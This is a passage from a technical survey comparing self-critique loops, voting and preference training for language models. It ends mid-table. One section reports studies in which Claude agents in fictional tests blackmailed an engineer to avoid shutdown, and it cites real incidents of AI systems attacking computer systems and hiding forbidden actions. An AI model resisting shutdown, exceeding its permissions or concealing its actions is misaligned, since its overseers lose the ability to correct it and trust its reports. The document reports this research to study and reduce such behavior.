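One draft followed by three rounds of critique and revision takes 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 calls, so the loop should also be compared with a vote among seven independent drafts. At the rates used in the section on stopping, each revision keeps 90% of correct answers and fixes 30% of wrong ones. A model that starts at 60% accuracy then reaches 71.8% after three revisions, almost 12 points above a single draft. But if each of seven independent samples is correct with probability 60%, at least four of them are correct 71.0% of the time, so a majority vote does about as well without a critic. The vote does better if the wrong answers differ from one another. It can do worse if questions vary in difficulty, because samples on a hard question may agree on the same wrong answer.

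The number of calls is a rough measure of computation because calls differ in length. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) counted every token that Self-Refine generated over its seven calls. The total equaled that of 4.8 to 6.4 ordinary samples, depending on the model and test. Providers also charge for input, and a critic's input includes the generator's output. When a model judged eight of its own solutions, it processed 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens for every token it generated, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for a plain vote.

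Waiting time favors independent samples even more. If every call takes 20 seconds, seven samples can run in parallel and finish in 20 seconds, while a seven-call loop takes 140 because each step depends on the one before. A fair comparison also requires both methods to have the same tools. A loop whose critic can run code has an advantage over a single call that can't, but that advantage may come from running code rather than from the loop.

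Voting doesn't suit proofs and programs, so the fair rival there is best-of-n sampling with the same critic and the same budget.

### Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline

One of the most striking results in the loop's favor comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six proof problems worth seven points each. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. In each test, one model filled every role, without tools:

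1. The model writes a solution. Its instructions put rigor ahead of the final answer and allow it to submit a partial result.
2. In a second call, it reviews and improves the draft.
3. As critic, it checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report. The report quotes each faulty passage and labels it a critical error, which breaks the proof, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete.
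4. An optional check deletes reported faults that are not real.
5. The model revises the solution using the report, and the new version goes back to step 3.
6. The system accepts a solution that passes the critic five times in a row. It rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

The critic's instructions forbid it to repair anything. When it finds a critical error, it skips whatever depends on that error but still checks the independent parts. When it finds a gap, it assumes that step's conclusion is true and continues. This way, one report can cover faults throughout the proof.

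The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of the three models and failed on Problem 6. Huang and Yang give the score as about 85.7%, although five out of six is 83.3%. One point for partial work on Problem 6 would explain the difference, since five perfect solutions earn 35 of the 42 points and 85.7% is 36 points. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that both companies' own systems scored 35 points that year.

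The scores that Huang and Yang set against this are far lower: GPT-5 reached 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and Grok-4 21.4%. These come from MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions. As *MathArena* (2025) describes, each model wrote 32 proofs per problem, compared them in a knockout tournament and submitted the winner to human graders. One grader who looked at some of the raw proofs estimated that scores would have been below 10% without the selection. So best-of-32 was already much better than a single call, and the pipeline still more than doubled its score. (*MathArena* lists Grok-4 at 5.0 points, or 12%, rather than 21.4%.)

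Memorized problems are unlikely to explain the gap, since both methods would have benefited from them. Huang and Yang conclude that the gap isolates the contribution of their pipeline, but they did not match the compute. The baseline needs about 63 calls per problem, 32 to generate proofs and 31 to compare them in a tournament. Huang and Yang ran their procedure "some number of times" until it succeeded. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), which reused the method, allowed up to 30 cycles per run and ten runs per problem, or up to 600 calls with one check and one revision per cycle.

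Part of the gain may also come from longer thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call and almost always ran out while writing the first draft. Huang and Yang describe step 2 as a way to give the model a second thinking budget. A model with a higher limit might do that part of the work in one call.

MathArena, an outside group, tested the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, whose problems appeared after the code's release. According to Huang and Yang, the pipeline scored 94.5% and the model alone 57.7%, which would have placed them 3rd and 92nd among 434 contestants. Because another group ran this test, it is better evidence that the pipeline works, but it is weaker evidence about compute efficiency because the baseline did not get the 32 samples used in the earlier comparison.

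These budgets can get large. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that used three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra in the 2026 olympiad. For each problem, the loop began with 384 drafts, judged each one 16 times and wrote up to 192 revisions per round. It scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff, by solving four problems completely and earning one point on each of the other two.

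The run generated 2.31 billion tokens and used 4,800 GPU-hours. The system had produced all six submitted proofs after 707 million tokens, so about 70% of the tokens did not affect the score. The four complete proofs were ready within 76 minutes. After the contest, the system generated another 610 million tokens working on Problem 6 and produced a proof that independent mathematicians unofficially gave four points out of seven.

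Moshkov and colleagues found that doubling the number of drafts from one version of the model added little, while a second version solved problems that the first could not. When a model's drafts repeat each other, adding drafts from a different model helps more than adding drafts from the same one, whether or not the system uses a loop.

### Earlier evidence for and against loops

Doubts about self-correction go back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, which Jie Huang and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2024. As Mirzaei summarizes it, asking a model to correct itself often made its answers worse when it had no feedback on whether they were right. Many earlier gains had depended on using the correct answer, which real users don't have, to decide when to stop.

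The 2024 finding applies to the models and prompts of its time. Huang and Yang's critic had no outside feedback either, but their loop still produced complete olympiad proofs. They used stronger models and gave the critic a detailed procedure for checking each step. The 2024 finding is a reason to test self-critique on each new model, but it doesn't show that self-critique must fail.

Another 2024 study, by Wang and colleagues, compared seven reasoning strategies at similar budgets, using models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Voting among the answers from several chains of thought often beat the more elaborate methods. Mirzaei points out that the study used only 100 questions per dataset and reported no margins of error, so chance could account for many of the differences.

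A similar comparison can be made between parallel and sequential sampling. Parallel samples are independent, while each sequential attempt can use the previous ones. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that sequential reasoning beat parallel voting at equal compute on three families of open models, GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2. A model can build on its earlier attempts without a separate critic, so this result supports revision more than outside criticism.

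### Tests at equal cost

Mirzaei repeated the comparison with better statistics and matched token use more closely. The models were Qwen2.5 versions with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the questions were 150 school math problems (GSM8K) and 150 competition problems (MATH-500). Wang and colleagues had set one budget cap for every method, whereas Mirzaei measured how many tokens each method generated and compared it with a vote that used the same number. The table gives the results for Self-Refine with three rounds.

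| Model and test | One call | Self-Refine | Vote at equal cost | Self-Refine minus vote (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% | −6.3 (−11.5 to −1.2) |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% | −6.3 (−11.8 to −0.8) |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% | −4.7 (−8.5 to −1.3) |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% | −5.1 (−10.5 to +0.1) |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% | −3.6 (−6.9 to −0.9) |
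| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0) |

In five of the six settings, Self-Refine was exactly as accurate as a single call, because three rounds of critique and revision either left the answers unchanged or introduced as many errors as they corrected. None of the methods Mirzaei tested was reliably better than the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. Methods were reliably worse in ten comparisons, and in all ten the model judged or rewrote its own work.

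In a second test, Mirzaei had the model generate eight solutions and pick the one it judged best, then compared that choice with the most common answer among the same eight. The most common answer scored 5 to 17 points higher at the two smaller model sizes. At 7 billion parameters the lead was 1 to 2 points, which could be due to chance. The smallest model chose whichever solution came first about three-quarters of the time. Judging thus did less harm as the models grew, but rewriting did not improve in the same way.

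In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion on similar models. Their method draws eight solutions, puts each through four rounds of continuation, critique and correction, and then votes. It usually beat a plain vote over eight samples. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 81.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 29.4% to 58.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Both methods start from eight samples in these comparisons, but the vote makes 8 calls and the full method makes 8 + 8 × 4 × 3 = 104. Most of the large gain came from continuing and rewriting the solutions, since the 1.5B model still reached 55.6% with the critique step removed. The model's low starting score may also be due to the set-up. In Mirzaei's test, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 58.0% with a plain vote over eight samples, on 150 questions from the same benchmark.

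The better-controlled evidence favors voting over self-critique for small models on math questions with short answers, when both methods use equal compute. This may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. In the exact-feedback experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 corrected nearly every fault they were told about, which few small models could do. It is unknown whether they would also beat voting at equal compute when they have to find the faults themselves.

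### Models that check their own reasoning

A reasoning model already drafts, checks and corrects within one call, which leaves less for an outside loop to do. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how useful this internal checking is, using 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five math benchmarks. Another model marked each point where the reasoning reached an answer, and the researchers compared each answer with the next.

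More than 90% of the checks confirmed the earlier answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a correct one. The text after the first answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. If a model spends 40% of its tokens this way, leaving out the checks would free enough tokens for two-thirds of another attempt. The models also rechecked easy problems more than hard ones.

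This method counts only what happens after the first complete answer. It leaves out errors that a model notices partway through a derivation, so the study underestimates internal checking as a whole. Early errors can still be hard to undo. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when the first step pointed to a wrong answer, the final answer was usually wrong too.

In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) tested whether a reasoning model can choose correctly between its own answers. They took one answer from partway through Qwen3-8B's reasoning and one from the end. When the two differed, the model saw both without labels and picked one. It chose the final answer more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, the model chose it 6.7% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge, and never on MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning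 problems. A same-model critic with this bias would almost always approve the generator's final answer.

Shen and Yao's remedy uses other models only when the two answers disagree, which happened on about 17% of questions. Three models then solve the question without seeing or critiquing either answer, and their votes decide. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose by 3.05 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.45 for Qwen3-8B. Part of the gain may come from using a stronger model, since at least one of the three, Llama-3.3-70B, is far larger than either Qwen model.

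An outside loop adds independent checks and a separate stopping rule, and it can continue after the model has used up its thinking budget. Aletheia's lead over Deep Think suggests that such a loop helps even a model that reasons at length. The best system on a hard mathematics test, described in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, was a ChatGPT model that could consult Claude, Gemini and other models when stuck. It solved six or seven of ten problems, at a significant cost.

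Some designs run the outside check during generation. *Once-More* (Gao, Ng and Wang, 2026) divides the output into units such as sentences, equations or code blocks. The system calls the critic only when token probabilities show that the model was unsure, for example on the most uncertain quarter of units. If the critic rejects a unit, the model rewrites it using the critic's feedback, and the system lowers the probability of the tokens the model chose before. If the second version also fails, the system returns to an earlier checkpoint. This can stop an error before later steps build on it, and it generates fewer tokens than older methods that revise finished drafts. The paper compares the method with direct generation and three self-correction methods, but a vote among single-pass outputs using the same amount of compute would be a more demanding test.

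### Where a production agent's gains came from

In a working product, a loop usually comes with better prompts, tools and routing between models. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) tried to separate the effects of these parts in Leni, a business analyst agent sold by a company Dastidar founded.

The clearest results come from 400 spreadsheet tasks in which Claude Opus 4.6 edits a workbook. The library it uses writes formulas without calculating them, so the loop opens the file in LibreOffice, recalculates every formula and reads the values back. A specialist model with about 4 billion parameters compares these values with the task and flags any discrepancy. Opus then makes a repair, and the loop runs at most twice.

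| Configuration | Tasks solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a minimal prompt | 321 | 80.25% |
| With Leni's prompts and scaffolding, including self-checks | 359 | 89.75% |
| With the recalculation loop as well | 365 | 91.25% |

Scaffolding (the prompts, tools and control code around the model) accounts for 9.5 of the 11 points, and the loop for 1.5. The starting figure comes from a public leaderboard rather than a new run. The model also does some checking of its own work in the middle configuration, so the 1.5 points are the gain from adding recalculation and an independent critic to self-checks.

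The loop added so little because the critic missed most of the errors. In Dastidar's records, the critic flagged eight workbooks, all of them faulty, and Opus repaired six. The critic passed the other 32 faulty workbooks, a false acceptance rate of 80%, and rejected none of the 357 correct ones. If p is the share of tasks that are already correct, c the share of errors the critic catches and r the share of caught errors the generator repairs, the loop adds (1 − p)·c·r. False rejections would subtract p·f·b, where f is the false rejection rate and b is the chance that the needless revision breaks a correct answer. Here p is about 0.90, c is 0.20, r is 0.75 and f is zero, so the loop adds 1.5 points. At the same repair rate, a critic that caught all 40 errors would have led to about 30 repairs, or 7.5 points.

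The loop repaired six workbooks with the specialist, but only two when Opus compared the values itself. This fits the evidence on shared blind spots, but it rests on one run and a difference of four tasks. Dastidar did not try a different large model as critic, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the critic's independence and how much from its special training.

The pattern was similar but less certain on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that need many tool calls. Accuracy rose from 60% to 70% with separate planning and execution, then to 74% when the system chose a model for each step, and to 75.2% with checks against the plan. The first three figures are internal estimates.

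A third test used 100 questions built on invented facts or methods. Before answering, Leni must split each question into claims and judge whether they are real. With Opus 4.6, the share of questions it correctly refused to answer as posed rose from 87% to 97%. The check is the only scaffolding in this test, so its effect doesn't need to be separated from that of other scaffolding. Extended thinking made strong models worse at this test, perhaps because they used the extra effort to build an answer on the false premise.

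Dastidar has not compared the loop with best-of-n sampling at an equal token budget or measured how much delay it adds. The figures show which parts of Leni raised its scores, but not whether more samples from Opus would have done the same.

### When one pass is enough

A loop is worth its cost when the value of a correct answer, multiplied by the gain in accuracy, exceeds the extra cost. Suppose one call costs 2 cents and a seven-call loop costs 14 cents. If the loop adds 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, a correct answer has to be worth more than $0.12/0.015, or $8. If it adds 30 points, the threshold falls to 40 cents. The loop also has to be a better use of the extra 12 cents than the alternatives.

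Single-pass generation is the better choice when the model already gets nearly everything right, as with routine rewording, reformatting or simple code, because there are few errors to fix and each revision might introduce new ones. It also suits live conversation and code completion, where waiting for several calls would be worse than an occasional mistake. For simple factual questions, money is better spent on a search than on a second call to the same model.

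When a single call is not reliable enough for calculations or other problems with short answers, the first thing to try is sampling several answers and taking the most common one. This is quick because the samples can run in parallel, and it needs no critic. If the samples keep giving the same wrong answer, a different model is more likely to help than more samples.

The case for loops is strongest where a program can check the result, as in coding, planning and spreadsheet work. The comparison should still let the single agent use that program, since an agent that can run the tests before submitting its work may not need an outside critic to find the faults those tests reveal.

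Long proofs are the other good case for loops, for different reasons. Voting is impractical, a wrong proof wastes an expert's time, and hours of computing may be acceptable for an important result. The olympiad systems show that loops can succeed on long proofs, though an expert still has to read the proofs they accept. In Nemotron's contest run, both the system's own critic and a separate panel of models estimated a score of about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave.

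A developer who already runs a loop has part of the comparison, because the loop's first draft is the single-pass answer. To complete the test, the developer can draw extra samples on a few hundred of the same tasks, matching the loop's average compute. The test is worth repeating when a new model comes out.

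## Comparison with training-time preference alignment

A developer can train a model once to write better answers instead of making extra calls for every question. Preference alignment is the usual way to do this, and nearly every model used in a loop has already had some. The practical questions are how much a loop still adds after training, and how much of the loop's work training can replace.

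### The objective and its solution

Preference training balances two aims. The model should write answers that people like, and it should stay close to a reference model, usually the same model before preference training. For a prompt x, let π(y|x) be the probability that the model writes the answer y, and π_ref(y|x) the reference model's probability. The reward r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the answer. Training maximizes the average of

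r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

over answers that the model itself writes. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The constant β sets the price of moving. The best possible model under this objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β · log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

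Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference model writes the worse one, with reward 0, 90% of the time and the better one, with reward 2, 10% of the time. With β = 1, the weights are 0.9 × e^0 = 0.9 and 0.1 × e^2 ≈ 0.74, so the better answer's probability rises to 0.74/1.64, or 45%. A model that always wrote the better answer would get a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of log 10, about 2.3, for a net score of −0.3. The optimum scores 0.49, and the unchanged reference model scores 0.2. With β = 0.5 the better answer's probability would rise to 86%, and with β = 2 only to 23%. A smaller β therefore gives more weight to the reward but also causes more of the loss of diversity described earlier.

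DPO comes from the same formula. Solving it for the reward gives r = β · log(π*/π_ref) + β · log Z. Z cancels when the rewards of two answers to the same prompt are subtracted, so DPO needs no separate reward model. In the example, training multiplies the better answer's probability by 4.5 and the worse one's by 0.61, and the logarithm of 4.5/0.61 is 2, which is the difference in reward.

### A tendency and a check

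Training has made the better answer more likely, but the model in the example still writes the worse one 55% of the time, and no component checks which one a particular user receives.

A loop can add a sound verifier that tells the two answers apart, and draw up to five drafts. It then finds the better answer with probability 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, if the reference model generates the drafts, and 95% if the trained model does. Otherwise the loop returns nothing, whereas the trained model alone would return the worse answer more than half the time. Training and checking work well together here because training makes good drafts common enough for the verifier to find one.

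Like a loop, this kind of training can't add an answer that the generator never writes. The formula multiplies the reference model's probability, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero however high its reward.

### Arguments for training and for loops

The main argument for training is that a trained model answers in one call, at the usual price and speed. Training also shapes every role in a loop, because a model that has learned to follow instructions and admit uncertainty can do so when drafting, criticizing and deciding whether to stop.

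The main argument for a loop is that some facts become available only at the time of use. Suppose a shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14. The model won't be retrained that day, but a critic can look up the new policy and reject a draft that promises 30 days. A critic can also run tests on the user's code or open a source the user has uploaded. If no draft passes, the loop can withhold the answer.

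A single call to a trained model could also do much of this. The developer can put the new policy in the prompt, and training can teach the model to use it and to decline to answer when it doesn't know. This is a good alternative to a loop when the model uses such information reliably. When it doesn't, a separate check can catch drafts that don't follow the policy.

A more serious objection is that the critic usually comes from the same training. If the people who judged answers preferred confident wording, the model may learn to write confidently and, as critic, to approve of confidence. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe a related failure at Anthropic. They were collecting examples in which an AI agent could have reached its goal by acting unethically but did not. Selecting examples with the preference model used in Claude's RLHF produced worse results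 than using a prompted language model. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of appropriate behavior in this setting. A critic trained with that preference model would have the same weakness. The objection applies less to a program that runs tests, or to a critic that compares the draft with a document.

### Test-Time Preference Optimization

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, compared the two approaches directly by using a reward model in a loop and leaving the generator's parameters unchanged. For each question, their method (TPO) takes these steps:

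1. The generator writes five answers, and the reward model scores them.
2. The generator compares the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and explains in writing why one is better.
3. It turns this explanation into instructions for improvement.
4. It uses the instructions to write five new answers. The reward model scores them, and they join the pool.
5. The loop returns to step 2 with the best and worst answers in the pool. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the answer with the highest score.

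For a question about the best universities for robotics, four of the first answers scored −6.5, −5.2, −3.5 and −0.3. The generator's explanation was that the best answer described five universities and the worst named only one. For a question about finding water in the desert, its critique was that the worst answer was oversimplified, and the instructions were to add more examples and the limitations of each method.

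The reward model outputs only numbers, so the generator must infer the reasons for them when it writes a critique, and it can infer the wrong ones. For example, if the reward model gives answers higher scores just for being long, the generator may attribute those scores to the answers' detail and recommend adding more.

The main test used Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, which had learned from example answers but had no preference training. For a fair comparison, Li and colleagues trained a second version with DPO, using the same reward model to choose the preferred and rejected answers. The two versions therefore differed in whether those preferences were applied through training or through prompts. They also tested two models already aligned by their developers, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the 22-billion-parameter Mistral Small. The table gives results as percentages, with TPO run for two rounds.

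| Model | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard | XSTest | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama SFT | 27.8 | 16.8 | 44.1 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| Llama SFT with DPO | 32.3 | 23.1 | 50.4 | 89.8 | 63.4 |
| Llama SFT with TPO | 33.0 | 40.5 | 69.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama Instruct | 36.9 | 34.9 | 59.0 | 88.7 | 66.4 |
| Llama Instruct with TPO | 39.1 | 48.5 | 69.5 | 89.6 | 71.6 |
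| Mistral Small | 45.7 | 38.5 | 53.8 | 87.1 | 57.6 |
| Mistral Small with TPO | 53.4 | 60.5 | 72.2 | 90.7 | 62.2 |

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers an answer to one from a fixed baseline model. On AlpacaEval 2, TPO leads DPO by 17.4 points before adjusting for length and by 0.7 after, so longer answers probably explain most of the lead. Length is less likely to explain TPO's lead on the mathematics test, where answers are either right or wrong. But TPO generated 15 solutions per problem and DPO one, and the comparison did not include a vote among 15 DPO solutions.

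The evidence for improved safety is weak. Scores rose by only 0.9 to 3.6 points on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound unsafe. Scores also rose on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, but they came from the same reward model that guided the loop. They would rise even if the loop had only learned to produce responses that this model scores highly, as happened with the essays and their judge.

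Li and colleagues compared TPO with best-of-n sampling on 300 questions. A GPT-4 judge preferred TPO's answer 65.2% of the time when best-of-n sampled 30 answers, and 57.5% when it sampled 60. TPO made 19 calls to the generator, which produced 15 answers, two critiques and two sets of instructions. This is good evidence that the revisions helped, unless the judge was again favoring length. A variant that revised the best answer without reference to the worst improved less from the second round on.

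Adding rounds can also substitute for generating more answers per round. Four rounds with five answers each reached about the same reward score as two rounds with 15 each. This took 25 answers instead of 45, though the extra rounds take longer.

Whether TPO or DPO uses less computation depends on how many questions the system answers. Li and colleagues estimate that DPO training took 72,840 petaFLOPs (a petaFLOP is 10^15 arithmetic operations), while TPO takes about 9.3 per question. They stress how small the second figure is, but training happens only once, so TPO has used more computation after about 7,800 questions. Even if training took ten times as much computation as they estimate, a busy service would soon pass the point where TPO uses more. TPO is more attractive for rare or changing preferences, since a developer can swap in a different reward model without retraining the generator.

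It also needs a capable generator. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reward scores fell from round to round. Llama 3.1 8B followed exact feedback well in the experiment by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, so it may have more trouble working out useful criticism from two scores.

TPO still uses human preferences through the reward model, but it applies them when the generator answers a prompt instead of when the generator is trained.

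### How far alignment training carries over

The formula for π* describes the best behavior on every prompt, but developers can train on only a sample of prompts. They rely on the model to behave similarly on prompts outside the sample.

Kutasov and colleagues studied a case where alignment training did not prevent misbehavior. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of their alignment training had consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. The researchers think this training did not adequately cover situations like those in the tests, so the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction, about how an AI behaves. Misbehavior was more common when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude, which is some evidence for this explanation.

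They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also gives its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
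| Conversations advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations look least like the test, since the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Yet they worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large that was modeled on the test, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit of misbehavior. Data modeled on the test can mislead developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

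In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The experiments mostly used mid-sized and small Claude models, and Kutasov and colleagues say their tests cannot rule out harmful behavior in situations the tests did not cover.

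Two later reports differ on how well alignment training generalizes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers could already measure all ten failures. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions actual incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

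This uncertainty is a reason to check what a model does in use, especially in situations unlike its training. It is also a reason to doubt a critic that is itself a language model, since its judgment has to generalize to the same situations. The critic may also have less written reasoning to check than it used to. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A rule in ordinary code, such as one that blocks any payment without a person's approval, doesn't depend on written reasoning.

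### Critique and revision as training data

A developer can also run a loop during training and teach the model to produce the loop's results directly. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, is the best-known early example. A model answered harmful requests, criticized its answers using a written list of principles, and revised them. Anthropic trained the model on the revisions. In a second stage, a model judged which of two answers followed the principles better, and Anthropic used these judgments in preference training instead of human judgments about harmlessness.

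Kutasov and colleagues' advice data shows how much one such revision can matter. Claude wrote a dilemma, improved it and drafted a response. It then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit that part. When the researchers left out this last step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases instead of about 1%. When they left out the step that improved the dilemma, the rate rose only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

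SCoRe, published by Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2024, trained a model to correct its own answers instead. The model answered each question twice, and reinforcement learning rewarded a correct second answer. Under this reward, the model may learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it. To prevent this, SCoRe began by improving the second answer while keeping the first close to the model's original behavior. It later added a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

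### Teaching a critic to find errors

A critic can learn from correct final answers whether a solution is wrong, but not where the error is. DeepSeekMath-V2 addressed this with expert ratings and a meta-verifier. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found a method that needs neither. A model that can't spot an error on its own can often find it when it also sees a correct solution, because it then only has to compare the two.

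Wu and Raghunathan use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the problem, the attempt and a correct solution. The student receives only the problem and the attempt, writes a report, and learns to match the probabilities the teacher would give to each word. It is also rewarded for a correct verdict. After training, the student can act as a critic without the solution. Training the student to imitate the teacher's finished reports brought no gain. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that once a student trained this way departs from the teacher's wording, it is in a situation its training did not cover.

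The generator, Qwen3-8B, attempted hard competition mathematics problems. On problems it solved in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, the loop reached 20.6% with an untrained critic and 27.4% with the trained one. On problems it had never solved in 32 attempts, the trained critic as much as doubled the final score, but the score still reached only 5.5%. A trained critic half the generator's size did almost as well on the easier group (26.4%), and using it would reduce the compute needed to run the loop.

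The gains were much larger on science questions. On the hardest group, accuracy was 1.5% without a critic, 2.1% with an untrained one and 21.0% with a trained one. The far larger Qwen3-235B scored 8.0%, though it had one attempt and the loop had many.

To test the critic's explanations separately from its verdicts, Wu and Raghunathan replaced all verdicts with correct ones. On the easier group of problems, the untrained critic's explanations added 5.2 points compared with a bare message that the solution seemed wrong, and the trained critic's added another 3.2. Explanations therefore helped on these problems, unlike on most of the tasks Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4.

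### Alternating between solving and checking

Training a model to solve problems doesn't necessarily make it a better critic. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and then had them judge solutions written by another model. Training to solve problems lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy as a judge from 59.8% to 55.2%, while training only to judge its own solutions raised it to 65.7%.

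Training the models to judge solutions also improved the solutions they wrote themselves. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, with the average number of tokens per solution in brackets where the study compares it. In the alternating version, the model trained on solving problems for some steps, then on judging the solutions it had just written, and repeated this cycle.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
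|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% (1,604) | 28.5% (3,273) | 38.9% (4,458) |
| Judging only | 21.7% (1,227) | 29.5% (1,936) | 38.4% (1,152) |
| Alternating | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

The differences in accuracy are small, but the 7-billion-parameter model trained only to judge needed about a quarter of the tokens. Chen, Wang and colleagues think it had learned when a check was useful and skipped checks that weren't. In a separate test, they planted errors in partly finished solutions, and this model recovered more often than the one trained to solve problems.

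Mixing the two kinds of training within each step did worse than alternating between them for all three models. Alternating needs extra computation to prepare and train on the judging examples. The study covers only small models and mathematics.

### A critic that looks for the weakest point

Some answers have too many requirements to check them all during training. A biography may contain 30 claims, and a program can fail on any of countless inputs. *RLAC* (2025) trains a critic to name the one requirement that an answer is most likely to break. An outside validator, such as a fact-checking system or a test run, then checks only that requirement. The critic earns a point if the fault is real, and otherwise the generator does. A perfect critic would make this single check as strict as checking everything, because it would name a broken requirement whenever there was one.

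The biography experiments compared this with checking every claim and with a reward model that gives each text one score. These are the results for Qwen3-8B writing eight sentences.

| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | |
| Every claim checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
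| *RLAC* | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The method did about as well as full checking with less than a fifth of the checks, though its 2.2-point lead is uncertain because the test covered only 50 people. The reward model was a poor substitute for checking facts, lowering the share of correct claims in four-sentence biographies from 69.6% to 65.4%. The validator limits how far the critic can go wrong, because the critic gets no credit for inventing a fault.

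### Training without outside answers

All three of these methods use something from outside the model, either correct answers or a fact checker. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested training without any such outside source. Their models received only questions, which were puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model wrote solutions and judged them, and DPO trained it to prefer those it had accepted. In another version, the model revised solutions it had rejected, and the training pairs came from revisions it then accepted. The training puzzles had two or three characters, and the test puzzles had up to eight. The table gives the accuracy of three Gemma 3 models, using the best setting for the model's own verdicts.

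| Source of training signal | 1B | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
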